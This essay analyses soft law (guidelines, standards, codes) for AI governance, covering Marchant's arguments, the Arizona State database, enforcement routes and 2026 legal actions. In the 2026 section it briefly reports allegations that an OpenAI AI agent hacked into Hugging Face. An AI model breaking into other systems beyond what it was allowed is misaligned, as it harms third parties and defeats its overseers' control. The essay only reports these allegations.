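# Soft law for AI: the case for governing by guidelines, standards and codes

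## What soft law is and why it is said to suit AI

Soft law consists of instruments that set "substantive expectations" but that government cannot directly enforce. This definition, which others writing on AI have since adopted, comes from *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Soft law includes guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct, certification schemes and statements of principle. A company does not break the law by ignoring a guideline it never adopted. Hard law is legislation and regulation, which a government can back with penalties. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU proposed in 2021 and enacted in 2024, and which prohibits some uses of AI outright, including social scoring (Hadfield and Clark, *Regulatory Markets*, 2023, since updated).

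Principles are the loosest kind of soft law. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. One holds that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Private standards are more detailed, and engineers or industry bodies usually write them. The IEEE, one of the world's largest engineering societies, began work on P7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of a code of conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among its first signatories, and they undertook to publish more about how they test their models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI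 Act, so the code is close to hard law. In certification, an outside body checks a product or an organisation against a set of requirements and vouches for the result. The IEEE was working on a certification method for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias when Brookings published *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* in 2020.

Soft law is broader than self-regulation because governments write it too. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

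Much of the argument for governing AI this way comes from Arizona State's Center for Law, Science and Innovation, which Marchant directs. Working with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher who held a fellowship there, he studied how soft law had worked for earlier technologies, then compiled a database of 634 soft law programs for AI and collected proposals for better ones. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the project, according to the introduction to some of its papers by Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021). Charles Koch, the industrialist behind the foundation, has long financed free-market causes. Two staff members of the Charles Koch Institute wrote one of the papers, recommending hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use. The funding is a reason to test the argument carefully, but it does not explain the argument's origin, since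 Marchant was publishing on the gap between technology and law in 2011, nine years before the project's first workshop.

### Marchant's argument

Marchant's 2019 essay begins with a tweet in which Elon Musk called for regulators to treat AI as they treat food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant argued that such comprehensive regulation was not coming soon, and gave five reasons.

AI is used across many industries. Hiring software, diagnostic tools and self-driving cars fall under different agencies and matter to different groups, so a coordinated response has to involve many bodies. Regulators have also traditionally dealt with health, safety and the environment, and many of AI's risks fall outside every agency's remit. Marchant's examples are technological unemployment, relationships between people and machines, biased algorithms and existential risk from future superintelligent systems.

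His third reason is the pacing problem: the technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. Marchant later added, in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), that an approval process built on a single review does not work for a system that keeps learning after its release, and that new rules soon go out of date. Fourth, nobody knows how AI's risks and benefits will develop, so it is hard to regulate in advance. Finally, governments hesitate to slow their own companies because they fear losing a technological race.

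Of these reasons, only the pacing problem is a claim about an inherent limit of law, and most of the argument rests on it. Scattered or missing jurisdiction results from statutes, so a new statute could fix it. Uncertainty makes any rule harder to write, voluntary or not, and Marchant concedes that it is why so much soft law is vague. Fear of foreign competitors affects governments' willingness to regulate far more than their ability to do so.

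Marchant weighs this against the advantages of soft law. The bodies that write it can adopt and revise it without going through government rulemaking. They can try several approaches at once and learn which work. Drafting rules together can make companies, officials and campaigners less adversarial. Soft law is also not limited to the subjects a statute covers or to one country. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that states negotiate imprecise or non-binding agreements faster because they give up less sovereignty and need no ratification. The same paper notes that such agreements put less pressure on states to comply.

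Speed is the most important advantage of soft law for AI, but only some instruments have it. A company can publish principles in an afternoon, while the Brookings report, which is friendly to soft law, acknowledges that standards can take years and are not always faster than legislation. The IEEE launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and in early 2019 expected its fourteen standards to take until the end of 2021. In Europe, work on the technical standards meant to supply the detail of the AI Act began in May 2023 and was projected to finish in 2026, about as long as the Act itself took from proposal to enactment. Standards are easier to revise than legislation, however. IEEE engineers have updated the Wi-Fi standard for decades as the hardware improved.

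Experimenting with many overlapping programs also leaves developers unsure which to follow, so the coordination problem that Marchant finds in government occurs outside it too. He and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee to track all the programs, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring the parties together. They left open who would pay for it and how it would earn trust.

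### Second best, or best?

In 2019 Marchant concluded that soft law was a "second best" solution that would be the default for most AI governance while comprehensive legislation was missing, and that regulators should still regulate whatever parts of AI they could. His 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, had a bolder headline, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*. His law school repeated the claim in *Professor Gary Marchant on Why Soft Law is the Best Approach for AI Problems*.

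The text is more careful than its headline. Marchant allows that "we might ideally prefer hard law" but argues that it would be irresponsible to wait for it. He closes by adapting Churchill's line about democracy, saying that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. His only point that adds much to the 2019 argument is that legislators often enact hard law before people agree on or understand the problem.

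His premises support the 2019 conclusion. If legislation is slow, hard to coordinate, prone to error and unwelcome to governments in a race, something else has to fill the gap in the meantime. Showing that soft law is *better* than legislation would require comparing how many companies follow the voluntary rule and how much harm it prevents with what a realistic statute would have done in its place. None of the five reasons makes that comparison, and a government's reluctance to pass a law is not evidence that the law would have been worse. By Marchant's own account, about two-thirds of the programs in the database had no public mechanism for making sure that anyone carried them out.

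The headline can be read more narrowly, as a claim about what to do before a statute exists. This reading is close to the "second best" view, and it is plausible if soft law is the only option in the meantime. But existing law may be another option, as Marchant's own historical example suggests.

The example is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Around 2006, Marchant took part in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law could govern it. Fifteen years later, he reported that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology, so anyone who had insisted on one would still have been waiting.

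This is a fair warning against waiting, but it is weaker evidence for the pacing problem. Even a slow legislature can draft a statute in fifteen years, so the more natural explanations are that too few people wanted one or that existing powers seemed good enough. Marchant's 2023 article suggests the latter. It lists nanotechnology, along with the internet and biotechnology, as a field that the United States has governed primarily through existing agencies and statutes, with private initiatives as a supplement. If so, nanotechnology was subject to hard law, though none written specifically for it.

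### Can law keep up?

American rulemaking is slow. The Brookings report notes that an agency often needs more than a year to get from a proposed rule to a final one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes the "ossification" of the process, in which procedural and analytical requirements have piled up until agencies avoid making rules and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. This supports Marchant's point about delegated rulemaking. But Dickinson considers the retreat into guidance a loss of transparency and democratic accountability, which complicates the case for soft law as the nimble alternative.

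Dickinson's remedy differs from Marchant's. On this view, legislators should mostly avoid new statutes, because courts can already apply the law of tort, contract and fraud to new technology without anyone rewriting it. Even for those who favour new statutes, this raises a difficulty, because the pacing problem affects rules about particular technologies. A general rule against deceiving customers does not go out of date when someone starts using a language model to deceive them.

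Marchant's 2023 article supplies evidence on both sides. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced that it would apply credit statutes from the 1970s and its general power over unfair or deceptive practices to AI. It has since brought cases and required offending companies to destroy the algorithms concerned. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, but its approval model assumes that a device stays the same once on the market. When the agency explored a more flexible "pre-certification" route for software, it concluded that its statute did not allow one. The FTC could apply old law to AI because that law was broad, while the FDA was bound by the procedure its older statute prescribed.

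How quickly a law becomes outdated therefore depends a good deal on how legislators write it. The AI Act uses both a flexible test and a fixed threshold. It defines the most capable general-purpose models partly by comparison with the most advanced ones, so the test changes as the technology advances. It also presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a number somebody will have to revisit as hardware and methods change.

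Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) accept the pacing problem but think a deeper one lies behind it. Regulators of drugs and cars can draw on long experience and settled test methods, whereas many of the methods for predicting and constraining an AI system do not yet exist. A broadly drafted statute may therefore require that a system be safe and still leave everyone unsure how to check. This is a better argument for soft law than speed is, because even a prompt legislature would need technical standards. Governments have responded by handing the detail to private standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark see a democratic deficit in this, since choices about fairness or acceptable risk then fall to people voters cannot remove, and that is an argument against leaving the standards to industry.

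Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, takes a position between these. He wrote "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law" for *Technology and Society*'s 2021 special issue on soft law, which grew out of the Arizona State project. In a comment published by Stanford CIS, titled *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, Calo says that "some omnibus AI law" is impossible and proposes asking which assumptions of existing law and policy AI has broken. He agrees with Marchant about AI's breadth, but his approach still leaves legislators plenty to do. An obvious assumption to start with would be the FDA's, that devices do not change.

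### Slowness as a choice

Some of the delay in legislating had little to do with the speed of the technology. Many members of the European Parliament had asked for AI legislation, but in 2018 the European Commission declined to propose any and promised guidelines instead. Three years later it changed its mind and proposed the AI Act, though AI had not slowed down. China brought in binding rules in March 2022 that, among other things, stop companies from using algorithms to charge different users different prices. In the United States, the White House told agencies in 2020 guidance to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Congress passed a statute coordinating federal AI research, but not the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required impact assessments for high-risk automated decisions.

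Federal AI bills continue to stall. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, blames partisan conflict. One of the bills, the AI Civil Rights Act, dates from 2024 and had not reached a floor vote by September 2026.

The case for soft law as a default holds for people who need guidance this year, almost regardless of why there is no statute. How long it should remain the default depends heavily on the reason. If AI changes too fast for legislation to keep up, soft law is close to a permanent arrangement. If the obstacle is a lack of political will, an election or a scandal could remove it, and it then matters whether voluntary rules make legislation more or less likely.

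Critics suspect that soft law makes hard law less likely. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, call AI ethics principles "a poor substitute for laws" and want lawmakers to set substantive limits. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI governance, adds that organisations have often used their internal guidance to argue that hard law is unnecessary.

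Marchant and Gutierrez have an answer to the first complaint. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael call soft law an "interim solution" in their introduction to the special issue that included Calo's paper, and they say it is not meant to reduce the need for regulation. Elsewhere they say that soft law alone will not solve every governance problem. They could also cite Marchant's 2019 essay, which says that voluntary rules give later legislators something to learn from.

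The second complaint is harder for them to answer. Writing about self-driving cars in 2021, Marchant argued that private standards have a chance of working because companies hope to prevent formal regulation. If he is right, the threat of hard law helps make soft law work, and a company that complies for this reason expects the government not to pass a statute in return.

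## The Arizona State database of 634 AI soft-law programs

To find out whether companies follow voluntary rules or merely use them to hold off legislation, researchers first need to know what rules exist. Gutierrez, Marchant and a small team spent a year and a half compiling a database of them, according to ASU Law. When they released it in 2021, it was the largest collection of AI soft law to date.

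### How the team built it

The team carried out a scoping review, in which researchers set their criteria in advance, search widely and chart what exists on a subject, usually without judging whether it works. The Council of Europe used the same method to map AI ethics documents.

To be included, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, deal with the governance or management of an AI method or application, and be published by 31 December 2019. Gutierrez and Marchant's *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs* words the second requirement slightly more strictly, saying that a program had to "emphasize" AI governance, so a passing mention was presumably not enough.

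The team then labelled each program in two ways. Fourteen variables describe the program as a whole, including its type, where it came from and who led it. A second set of labels records the topics in its text, using 15 themes divided into 78 sub-themes. The OECD's AI principles, for example, touch on 10 of the themes and 18 of the sub-themes, according to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's summary on the OECD's AI policy site.

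The text labels show how often themes appear in the programs. Education and the displacement of labour was the most common of the 15 themes, with 815 excerpts, and general transparency was the most common sub-theme, appearing in 43% of programs. These counts do not measure commitment to act, because an excerpt may be a firm commitment or a sentence of concern. The labels are more useful for finding statements on a single subject across hundreds of documents. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) applies this approach to the buying of AI systems, and the project released a spreadsheet that classifies each relevant statement.

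### What the programs are

| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programs | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratoria or bans | 12 | 2% |

Almost four-fifths of the programs are principles, recommendations or strategies. Standards and codes, which are more likely to be specific enough for an outsider to check, make up 83 of the 634, or about 13%. About half of the standards concern autonomous vehicles, according to Hadfield and Clark, who cite the project's full report. That leaves roughly 30 for all other uses of AI combined. The total of 634 therefore overstates how much usable guidance existed, since a page of company principles counts as one program, just as an engineering standard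 does.

The earliest program in the database dates from 2001, and only 20 are from before 2015. About 90% appeared between 2017 and 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, which Gutierrez and Marchant wrote to launch the database. This fits Marchant's claim that people can produce soft law quickly, but most of the programs were less than three years old at the cutoff, too new for anyone to say much about their effects.

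The programs come from more than 60 countries and regions, but about 54% originated in the United States, in Europe or with international organisations. Sub-Saharan Africa (Kenya and Mauritius) and South Asia (India) appear least. Some of this imbalance may come from the search. Gutierrez said in a Carnegie Council interview, *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), that the team had focused mainly on programs in English and used Google Translate for the others it found. The search was therefore more likely to miss a ministry that published only in Korean or Portuguese.

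### Who writes soft law

Governments created 36% of the programs on their own, more than any other group. Alliances of governments, companies and non-profits created 21%, and alliances of companies and non-profits created 12%. Marchant recalled in the interview that federal agencies had planned to use soft law for nanotechnology too. At a private meeting about 15 years earlier, every agency present expected to rely on it, alongside existing regulation, for the next decade. They would need definitions and measurement methods before they could write new rules.

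The types of organization producing these programs differ by region. In the United States, governments acting alone produced 24% of programs, companies acting alone 23%, and alliances of companies and non-profits 21%. In Europe, governments acting alone produced 51% and companies acting alone just over 1%. Counting alliances, European governments took part in about 81% of programs. Adding up the American figures in the same way gives 43%. About half of international programs came from groups that combine governments, companies and non-profits.

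Gutierrez attributes the contrast to regulatory philosophy. Europe leans towards precaution, while the United States is more hands-off and, for instance, leaves much of data privacy to laws for particular sectors. That is plausible, but the way the team sorted programs may explain part of the gap. The published percentages are consistent with 70 European programs, only one of them from companies alone, which is surprisingly few for a continent with so many large firms. The Brookings summary mentions the United Kingdom and Europe as separate places of origin. If other European countries were also listed separately, the European group would consist largely of programs from continent-wide bodies such as the EU, which are mostly governmental.

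In the database, 82% of programs are meant to influence outsiders as well as the staff of the organisation that wrote them. The other 18% are internal, like Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines. Internal programs are easier to enforce, because a company can discipline an employee who ignores its principles, whereas the OECD can do little about a developer who ignores its principles.

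### Levers and roles

About 30% of the programs (roughly 190) publicly mention a mechanism for putting them into practice. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) examines the range of mechanisms available. The project classifies them by whether their resources come from inside the organisation or from independent third parties, and by whether they are levers (actions an organisation can take) or roles (people it puts in charge).

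Together these make four cells:

- **Internal levers** include training employees, designing procedures and setting aside a budget.
- **External levers** include third-party verification, in which an independent body checks whether the organisation does what the program requires.
- **Internal roles** include a "champion", a member of staff who takes up the issue and pushes it, or a dedicated unit.
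- **External roles** include a committee of outsiders that advises the organisation or supervises the program.

The categories of levers and roles overlap. *Soft law 2.0* lists committees as roles, while the Brookings summary gives them as an example of a lever, and a committee is arguably both. The distinction between internal and external matters more. Executives who find a program inconvenient can cut the training budget or reassign the champion, and outsiders may never hear of it. They have less control over an independent verifier, although they may still choose and pay it.

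These figures do not measure how strong the mechanisms are. A program that offers staff an annual training session and one that submits to outside audits both count among the 190. Marchant acknowledged in the interview that the mechanisms are not all equally effective. The count could also be too low, because some organisations may have procedures they never mention in public. Even so, Gutierrez and Marchant found the figure low enough to propose "Soft Law 2.0", in which every program would include incentives and mechanisms from the start.

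### Limits of the data

The database records only the content of documents, so it cannot be used to check whether a company that promised to train its engineers did so, or whether the training made a product safer. If two programs have similar texts, they look the same in the data, even if every firm in an industry follows one and the other was forgotten soon after publication.

The number of programs also doesn't show how large the legal gap was. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that in recent studies of the United States, about 88% of the regulatory gaps AI created needed only a clarification or amendment of existing law, while about 12% needed new, bespoke laws.

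The cutoff is the most serious limitation for anyone using the data today. It falls almost three years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the database contains nothing written in response to the spread of generative AI. Gutierrez said in mid-2021 that he would not be surprised if another 200 programs had appeared since the cutoff. The geography of AI governance has also changed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a continental AI strategy that the African Union issued in July 2024.

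Some figures also vary between the project's own accounts. The government share is 36% in the Brookings summary, about a third in *Soft law 2.0*, and "40-something percent" in Gutierrez's interview. The number of countries and regions is 64 or about 65, and the share of programs with a mechanism is 30% or about a third. Most of these differences are due to rounding, but the interview figure for governments is too high for rounding to explain, so the written 36% is safer to use.

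### Newer catalogues

The best-documented successor is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in July 2024 with several hundred entries. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a growing collection of the full text of binding laws and regulations, as well as standards and similar documents.

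One annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply to it, and a second reviews the result. The codes cover the risks a document addresses, the harms it is meant to prevent, its governance strategies, the sectors concerned, and the incentives it gives people to comply, from subsidies to fines. To test the method, the team gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 (1 is perfect), though it ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes.

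AGORA includes both hard and soft law, so researchers can compare the two, which the Arizona State data do not allow. It also has a different focus from the older database. Its coverage was most thorough for US federal laws and regulations enacted between 2020 and 2023, and it mainly collects documents from lawmakers, regulators and standard-setters. It excludes general laws that predate modern machine learning, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although official guidance applying that Act to discriminatory AI would qualify. Someone who relied on AGORA alone would therefore miss the old, broad statutes that the FTC has used against AI companies. Like the Arizona State data, AGORA covers only the content of documents.

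Other researchers have begun to build on the archive. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to check about 1,000 AGORA documents for ten technical terms that define which AI systems a document covers. Automated labelling like this would make it easier to keep up with a field that Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding".

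### Too many programs

Marchant and Wallach worried about fragmentation well before AI had hundreds of soft-law programs. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), they wrote that nanotechnology had over a dozen significant programs, including a risk framework from the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund and a European code of conduct for researchers. Several bodies held separate meetings on the same issues. Marchant and Wallach thought the variety was in some ways a strength, but that the efforts never combined into anything large enough to make a real difference.

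How much harm the overlap does depends on the kind of program. Hadfield and Clark cite research that found AI ethics guidelines converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. A developer can endorse five such sets of principles as easily as one. Overlapping standards do more harm, since incompatible test procedures cost companies money, but the database contains few standards. The greater harm in 2019 was probably that a company could choose the least demanding of so many programs.

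Marchant and Wallach proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee for each emerging technology. They compared it to an orchestra conductor, who plays none of the instruments. The committee would track programs, point out gaps and contradictions, give early warning of problems that no program covered, and score programs on how well they met their stated goals. Companies, officials and campaigners could meet there to negotiate a joint program where one was missing. With drones, for instance, the committee might point out privacy problems that the aviation regulator would not address, then work out with industry and advocacy groups how to handle them and who should pay.

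Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, extended the plan to an international committee with national and regional counterparts. They suggested starting with a Global Congress, held in a relatively neutral country, to draft preliminary guidelines on when developers may deploy algorithms that nobody can fully explain. They also wanted the committee to bring together insurers, research funders and journals that could put pressure on those who ignored soft law.

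They called funding "probably most problematic". They considered legislation, a private foundation, industry membership fees, and a mixture like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund together. The closest precedent for the committee, the International Council on Nanotechnology, shows the danger of relying on industry. It drew most of its money from companies that paid $50,000 a year to belong, and some campaign groups were reluctant to take part as a result. It was no longer active by 2015.

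Giving the committee authority is at least as hard. It would have no legal powers, so its influence would depend on its credibility. Marchant and Wallach admitted that this is circular, because a new body gains credibility partly by having influence. They hoped that respected figures, such as retired leaders from industry, government or the military, would found the committee. They did not settle who would choose its members or whom it would answer to.

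The committee's mandate makes this even harder. Marchant and Wallach (2013) already specified in their conference slides, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, that the committee should avoid regulation where possible. Under the 2015 version, it could recommend laws only when softer measures were impossible or insufficient. Yet Marchant and Wallach also wanted every side to see it as an honest broker. People who think an industry needs legislation now would have good reason to doubt the neutrality of a body that must try everything else first.

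AGORA and similar catalogues now collect much of what the committee was meant to collect, and they don't need anyone's consent. Scoring companies' programs and brokering agreements between rivals would require trust, and Marchant and Wallach could not explain how to win it.

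## How voluntary rules are enforced, and whether companies keep them

Even well-coordinated voluntary rules have no effect on a company that ignores them. In his 2019 essay, Marchant calls this the "Achilles' heel" of soft law and concedes most of what critics say about it. Careful firms are the ones that comply, so the rules do least about the companies most likely to cause harm. The wording is often too general for anyone to measure compliance. Some organisations adopt principles to look responsible without changing what they do, a practice known as ethics washing. Marchant adds that soft law is generally worse than regulation at reassuring the public that somebody is managing a new technology.

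In his essay for the Carnegie Council, Marchant notes that companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work with other firms' products or improve their reputation. A manufacturer that ignored the Wi-Fi standard, for example, would struggle to sell its products. But following some AI guidelines means giving up profit. His example is a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people. A company that obeys this rule loses that profit and may also lose customers to a competitor that ignores it.

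Marchant and Gutierrez respond with *Soft law 2.0*, a proposal they later developed in a law-journal article. They want the people drafting a program to decide at the start why a company would comply, and how it will carry out the program and show that it has. The incentives they list include avoiding stricter laws and gaining access to something the company needs, such as insurance. Reputation is another incentive, and certification, rankings and labels can make good or bad conduct more visible.

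Soft Law 2.0 relies on indirect enforcement, meaning pressure from outsiders, such as insurers and customers, who control something the company wants. A weakness is that drafters can write an audit into a code but cannot make these outsiders care about the result. How well this enforcement works depends on how much power the outsiders have over AI developers.

### Journals, funders, insurers and buyers

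Marchant's best example comes from stem-cell research. Editors of top journals require scientists who submit papers to show that they followed the agreed research standards, and few scientists can ignore the leading journals in their field. Marchant thinks it also matters that people see the standards as legitimate.

This could work for academic AI research, but it would do little to constrain companies, which can release a model without publishing a paper and may prefer to keep their methods secret. Grants and university rules have a similar limit. A funding agency can require applicants to follow a code, and Marchant suggests that universities could include compliance in annual staff evaluations or extend the remit of their biosafety committees. These measures affect people who depend on grants or academic posts, but investors and customers pay for most of the largest models.

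Insurers have a wider reach, because most companies want liability cover. An insurer can require a risk-management program before it sells a policy, as some did for nanotechnology. This puts pressure on a company when it buys or renews its cover, before anything has gone wrong. The pressure doesn't work if the company is rich enough to bear its own losses. It also doesn't work if insurers have too few past claims to know which precautions are effective. They may then exclude AI from the policy, which protects the insurer but does not necessarily make the product safer.

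Buyers can require certification before they sign a contract. Governments are especially well placed to do this because they buy so much, as Gutierrez argued in The Regulatory Review. Yet the word "procurement" appears in only 44 of the database's 634 programs. Gutierrez and Marchant collected 86 statements about procurement, and 72% of them were guidance that public bodies wrote for themselves. About a sixth were meant to speed up AI development, for example by supporting domestic industry. Some of the guidance could still put pressure on suppliers. The British government's guidelines, written with the World Economic Forum, tell agencies to keep testing an AI tool throughout its life. An agency that does so can catch a supplier whose product falls short of its promises, if it has staff who can run the tests and another supplier to turn to.

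Marchant says journals, funders, insurers and buyers could help enforce voluntary rules for AI, but his examples of this approach succeeding come from stem cells and nanotechnology.

### The threat of regulation

Video-game publishers created their own rating system to keep the government out of their industry, under a credible threat that legislators would pass a law. Ratings were a fairly easy concession because publishers could label a game's contents for parents and still sell it. Anyone can also check whether a game has a label. An AI company that agrees not to release a profitable model gives up much more, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has kept its promise.

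A mild threat backed the best-known AI pledges. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and promised "decisive action to keep Americans safe". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect. No comprehensive federal statute followed, and the government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

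The threat of regulation probably helped persuade AI companies to sign pledges, but it is less suited to making companies keep them. Once legislators have accepted a pledge, they may turn to other subjects, and they cannot respond to a breach unless they have a way to find out about it.

### When a company breaks its own code

Courts and consumer-protection agencies can act after a breach. Suppose an AI company announces that it has adopted a code requiring outside experts to test every model before release. A rival is about to launch a product, so the company releases its own model after a week of internal testing. The model gives a user dangerous medical advice, and the user follows it.

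Marchant proposes that the FTC use its power over deceptive practices against companies that publicly commit to a voluntary code and then break it. The agency would argue that the company had misled customers about something that mattered to them, such as whether outsiders had tested the product. It would not be enforcing the code itself, and it would not have to prove that the product's advice injured anyone.

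The injured user could sue for negligence instead. The user would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. The code is useful evidence of the standard of care because it describes what a careful developer does. Fryc's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Incentives or Obligations?*, quotes a federal court's view that advisory guidelines are admissible on this point, "while not conclusive". A jury could still decide, then, that a week of internal testing was enough. To prove causation, the user would have to show that outside testers would probably have found the fault, which may be the hardest part of the case.

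Voluntary standards can also matter in strict liability claims, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Courts in most American states consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective. Courts also consider them when setting punitive damages. Following a standard usually helps the defendant, but it has not always protected companies that knew about a remaining danger and did nothing, or that resisted a safer design because of its cost.

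Fryc claims that courts already use frameworks like the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define the standard of care. The decisions cited on industry standards do not establish this for AI, because they involve defendants such as a school district, a cruise line and carmakers. The principle is old and will probably apply to AI too, but a lawyer advising an AI company today would have to argue by analogy from such cases.

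A company that never adopts a code cannot deceive anyone about following it, so deception law has the greatest effect on the companies that promise most. It also gives their lawyers a reason to weaken those promises. If the company in the example had promised to use outside testers "where appropriate", the FTC would have a much weaker case. In a negligence suit, by contrast, an injured person can cite an industry standard against a company that never signed up to it. A standard from a body such as the IEEE works best, because it is better evidence of accepted practice than one company's principles. Negligence law could apply to some of the careless firms that soft law otherwise misses, but only after somebody has been hurt.

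### The consumer-protection cases of 2026

The FTC is investigating AI companies over safety, but the reporting on the inquiry does not mention broken pledges. The agency confirmed in October that it was seeking information about potential consumer-protection violations, as part of an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios, 2026). The FTC wants marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

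The marketing materials would be useful in a deception case, since they record what the companies told customers. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement, and it has not said whether it is pursuing deception or unfairness. The investigation began before companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, so a breach of that accord cannot have prompted it.

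A civil investigative demand gathers evidence for possible litigation and is not an accusation, but it can still be costly. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

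State governments have gone further and sued. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, making most of the claims in the example above. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, with possible penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week when it needed months of testing, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

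In August, state attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, after one of its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. By mid-October at least eight states were suing OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

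These are allegations, and they concern general assurances about safety more than the breach of a particular code. But if the states win, companies will have reason to be more careful about everything they tell the public about safety, including their voluntary commitments.

Consumer-protection law is therefore the most developed way to enforce voluntary AI rules. The FTC had already used it to make companies destroy algorithms, but none of the 2026 actions has yet penalised a developer for breaking a voluntary safety code. Using AI standards in negligence suits is plausible but largely untried, and pressure from journals and insurers is still mostly a proposal.

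### The White House commitments

With so little enforcement, the effect of voluntary rules depends largely on whether companies choose to keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

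Companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the firm try to make their models misbehave, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

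The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores. The team did not use leaks or press reports, and it stopped gathering evidence at the end of 2024.

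The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (4 of 30). The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

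A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to their business. Apple had only about five months to act before the evidence cutoff.

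The commitments were also narrow. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. A company that had not built such a model could argue that it had nothing to comply with yet. In September the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

The high scores also call for caution, because a company's own documents are weak proof of what it did and some indicators are easy to meet. Most large developers can point to something that "advances AI safety research". The scores also don't measure the pledge's effect, since a company like OpenAI might have tested its models and published reports on them without it. Forum members may have scored well because of pressure from their peers, but they are also some of the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and write it up.

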